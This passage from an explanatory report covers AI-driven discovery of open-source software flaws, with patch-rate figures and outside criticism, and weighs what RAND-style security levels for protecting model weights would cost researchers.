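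Aspen Digital reports that a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects produced 23,019 possible flaws, of which 1,587 had turned out to be real and serious by 22 May. Anthropic had reported about 530 of these to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 per cent. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives a broader count of 1,596 reported findings, of which 97 (6 per cent) had confirmed patches. If the 1,596 findings include the 530 serious flaws, maintainers had patched only about 2 per cent of the others, so they were apparently patching the serious ones first.

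These figures may understate the programme's eventual success. The count came only 45 days after the launch, when maintainers must have just received some of the reports. But a slow response is also dangerous, because several people know about each flaw before users have a patch.

Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and calls Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's public record of findings after five months. It agreed that AI is very useful for finding flaws, but found many discrepancies in the data and said that infrequent bulk updates made some dates misleading.

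Anthropic has since said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes to users. This should help AI companies indirectly, since they use much of the same open-source software. Until a fix arrives, a company that knows about a flaw can sometimes switch off the affected feature or write its own fix.

### Searching a small system first

An AI company has advantages over an outside attacker when it searches its own systems for flaws. It has the source code of its internal tools, knows how its machines connect, and can repair its own code without waiting for volunteers. But it has to find every flaw that matters, because an attacker may need only one.

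Whether the company can find every flaw depends largely on the size of the system. Suppose the company runs ten independent searches, each with a 30 per cent chance of finding any given flaw. Each flaw then has about a 3 per cent chance of escaping them all. In a small system with five flaws, there is an 87 per cent chance that none remain. In a large one with 500 flaws, about 14 remain on average, and the chance that none do is practically zero.

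These figures are invented, and they make the company's position look better than it would be because they assume that the searches are independent. A model that misses a flaw once may well miss it every time. AISLE found that different AI systems report very different flaws, which suggests that a company should use several systems.

Nevo estimates that leading AI companies have up to billions of lines of code, which no company could search completely. The programs that handle the weights can be much smaller. For SL4, RAND recommends shrinking them until the security team can review all the remaining code, often by hand. It recommends a team of about 100 people, including some who can find important zero-days, and for SL5 it adds a group that only looks for flaws.

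AI makes this review cheaper. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, a whole operating system, cost less than $20,000. At that price, a company could repeat a search of that size every week for about $1 million a year, plus the cost of staff to check and fix the findings. AI can also find careless mistakes in settings. Aspen Digital mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute used AI models at fairly low cost to confirm such mistakes in its own cloud systems.

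A company could therefore plausibly find most of the flaws in a small system before an attacker did, if it rarely changed the system and searched it again after each change and whenever a better model became available. It would have less control over the chips and network cards it buys, because they contain their makers' software, which the company may not be able to examine or repair.

### What researchers would give up

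The protections that depend least on flaws being scarce tend to interfere most with research. RAND acknowledges that popular programs for debugging models and studying how they work don't meet its SL3 rules, because they give users full access to the weights. SL3 also requires a security review before sensitive actions, which may cause significant delays.

At SL4, popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so much other code. The company would have to build a replacement or put great effort into securing the existing software. The security team could also veto changes to products and working practices, even commercially important ones.

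The *SL5 Standard* would go further by requiring the company to test and sign every program before it runs inside a Weight Enclave, so researchers could not write and run code there interactively. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, since the sites could exchange large amounts of data only by physically carrying encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might work with one delivery a day, but they call the idea speculative.

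RAND's experts argued most heatedly about limiting output. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they pictured different uses. A researcher who needs a few charts a day would hardly notice a limit. But a service that writes a billion words a day for its customers, at about six bytes a word, would send out roughly 2.2 terabytes a year, which is 44 times what a 5 per cent limit allows for a one-terabyte model.

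The company could spread this traffic over 44 protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. Together, the limits would allow more data to leave each year than the weights contain, so the company would have to rely more on checking what kind of data was leaving.

Better interfaces could reduce some of these burdens. If researchers can run most experiments without reading the weights, the company can restrict direct access to a few people without stopping everyone else's work. RAND thought this would ease the dispute over how many people need access, though building the interfaces takes engineers away from other projects.

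RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each security level than about which of them provided most of the protection, so a company that cannot afford every measure will find little agreement on which to choose.
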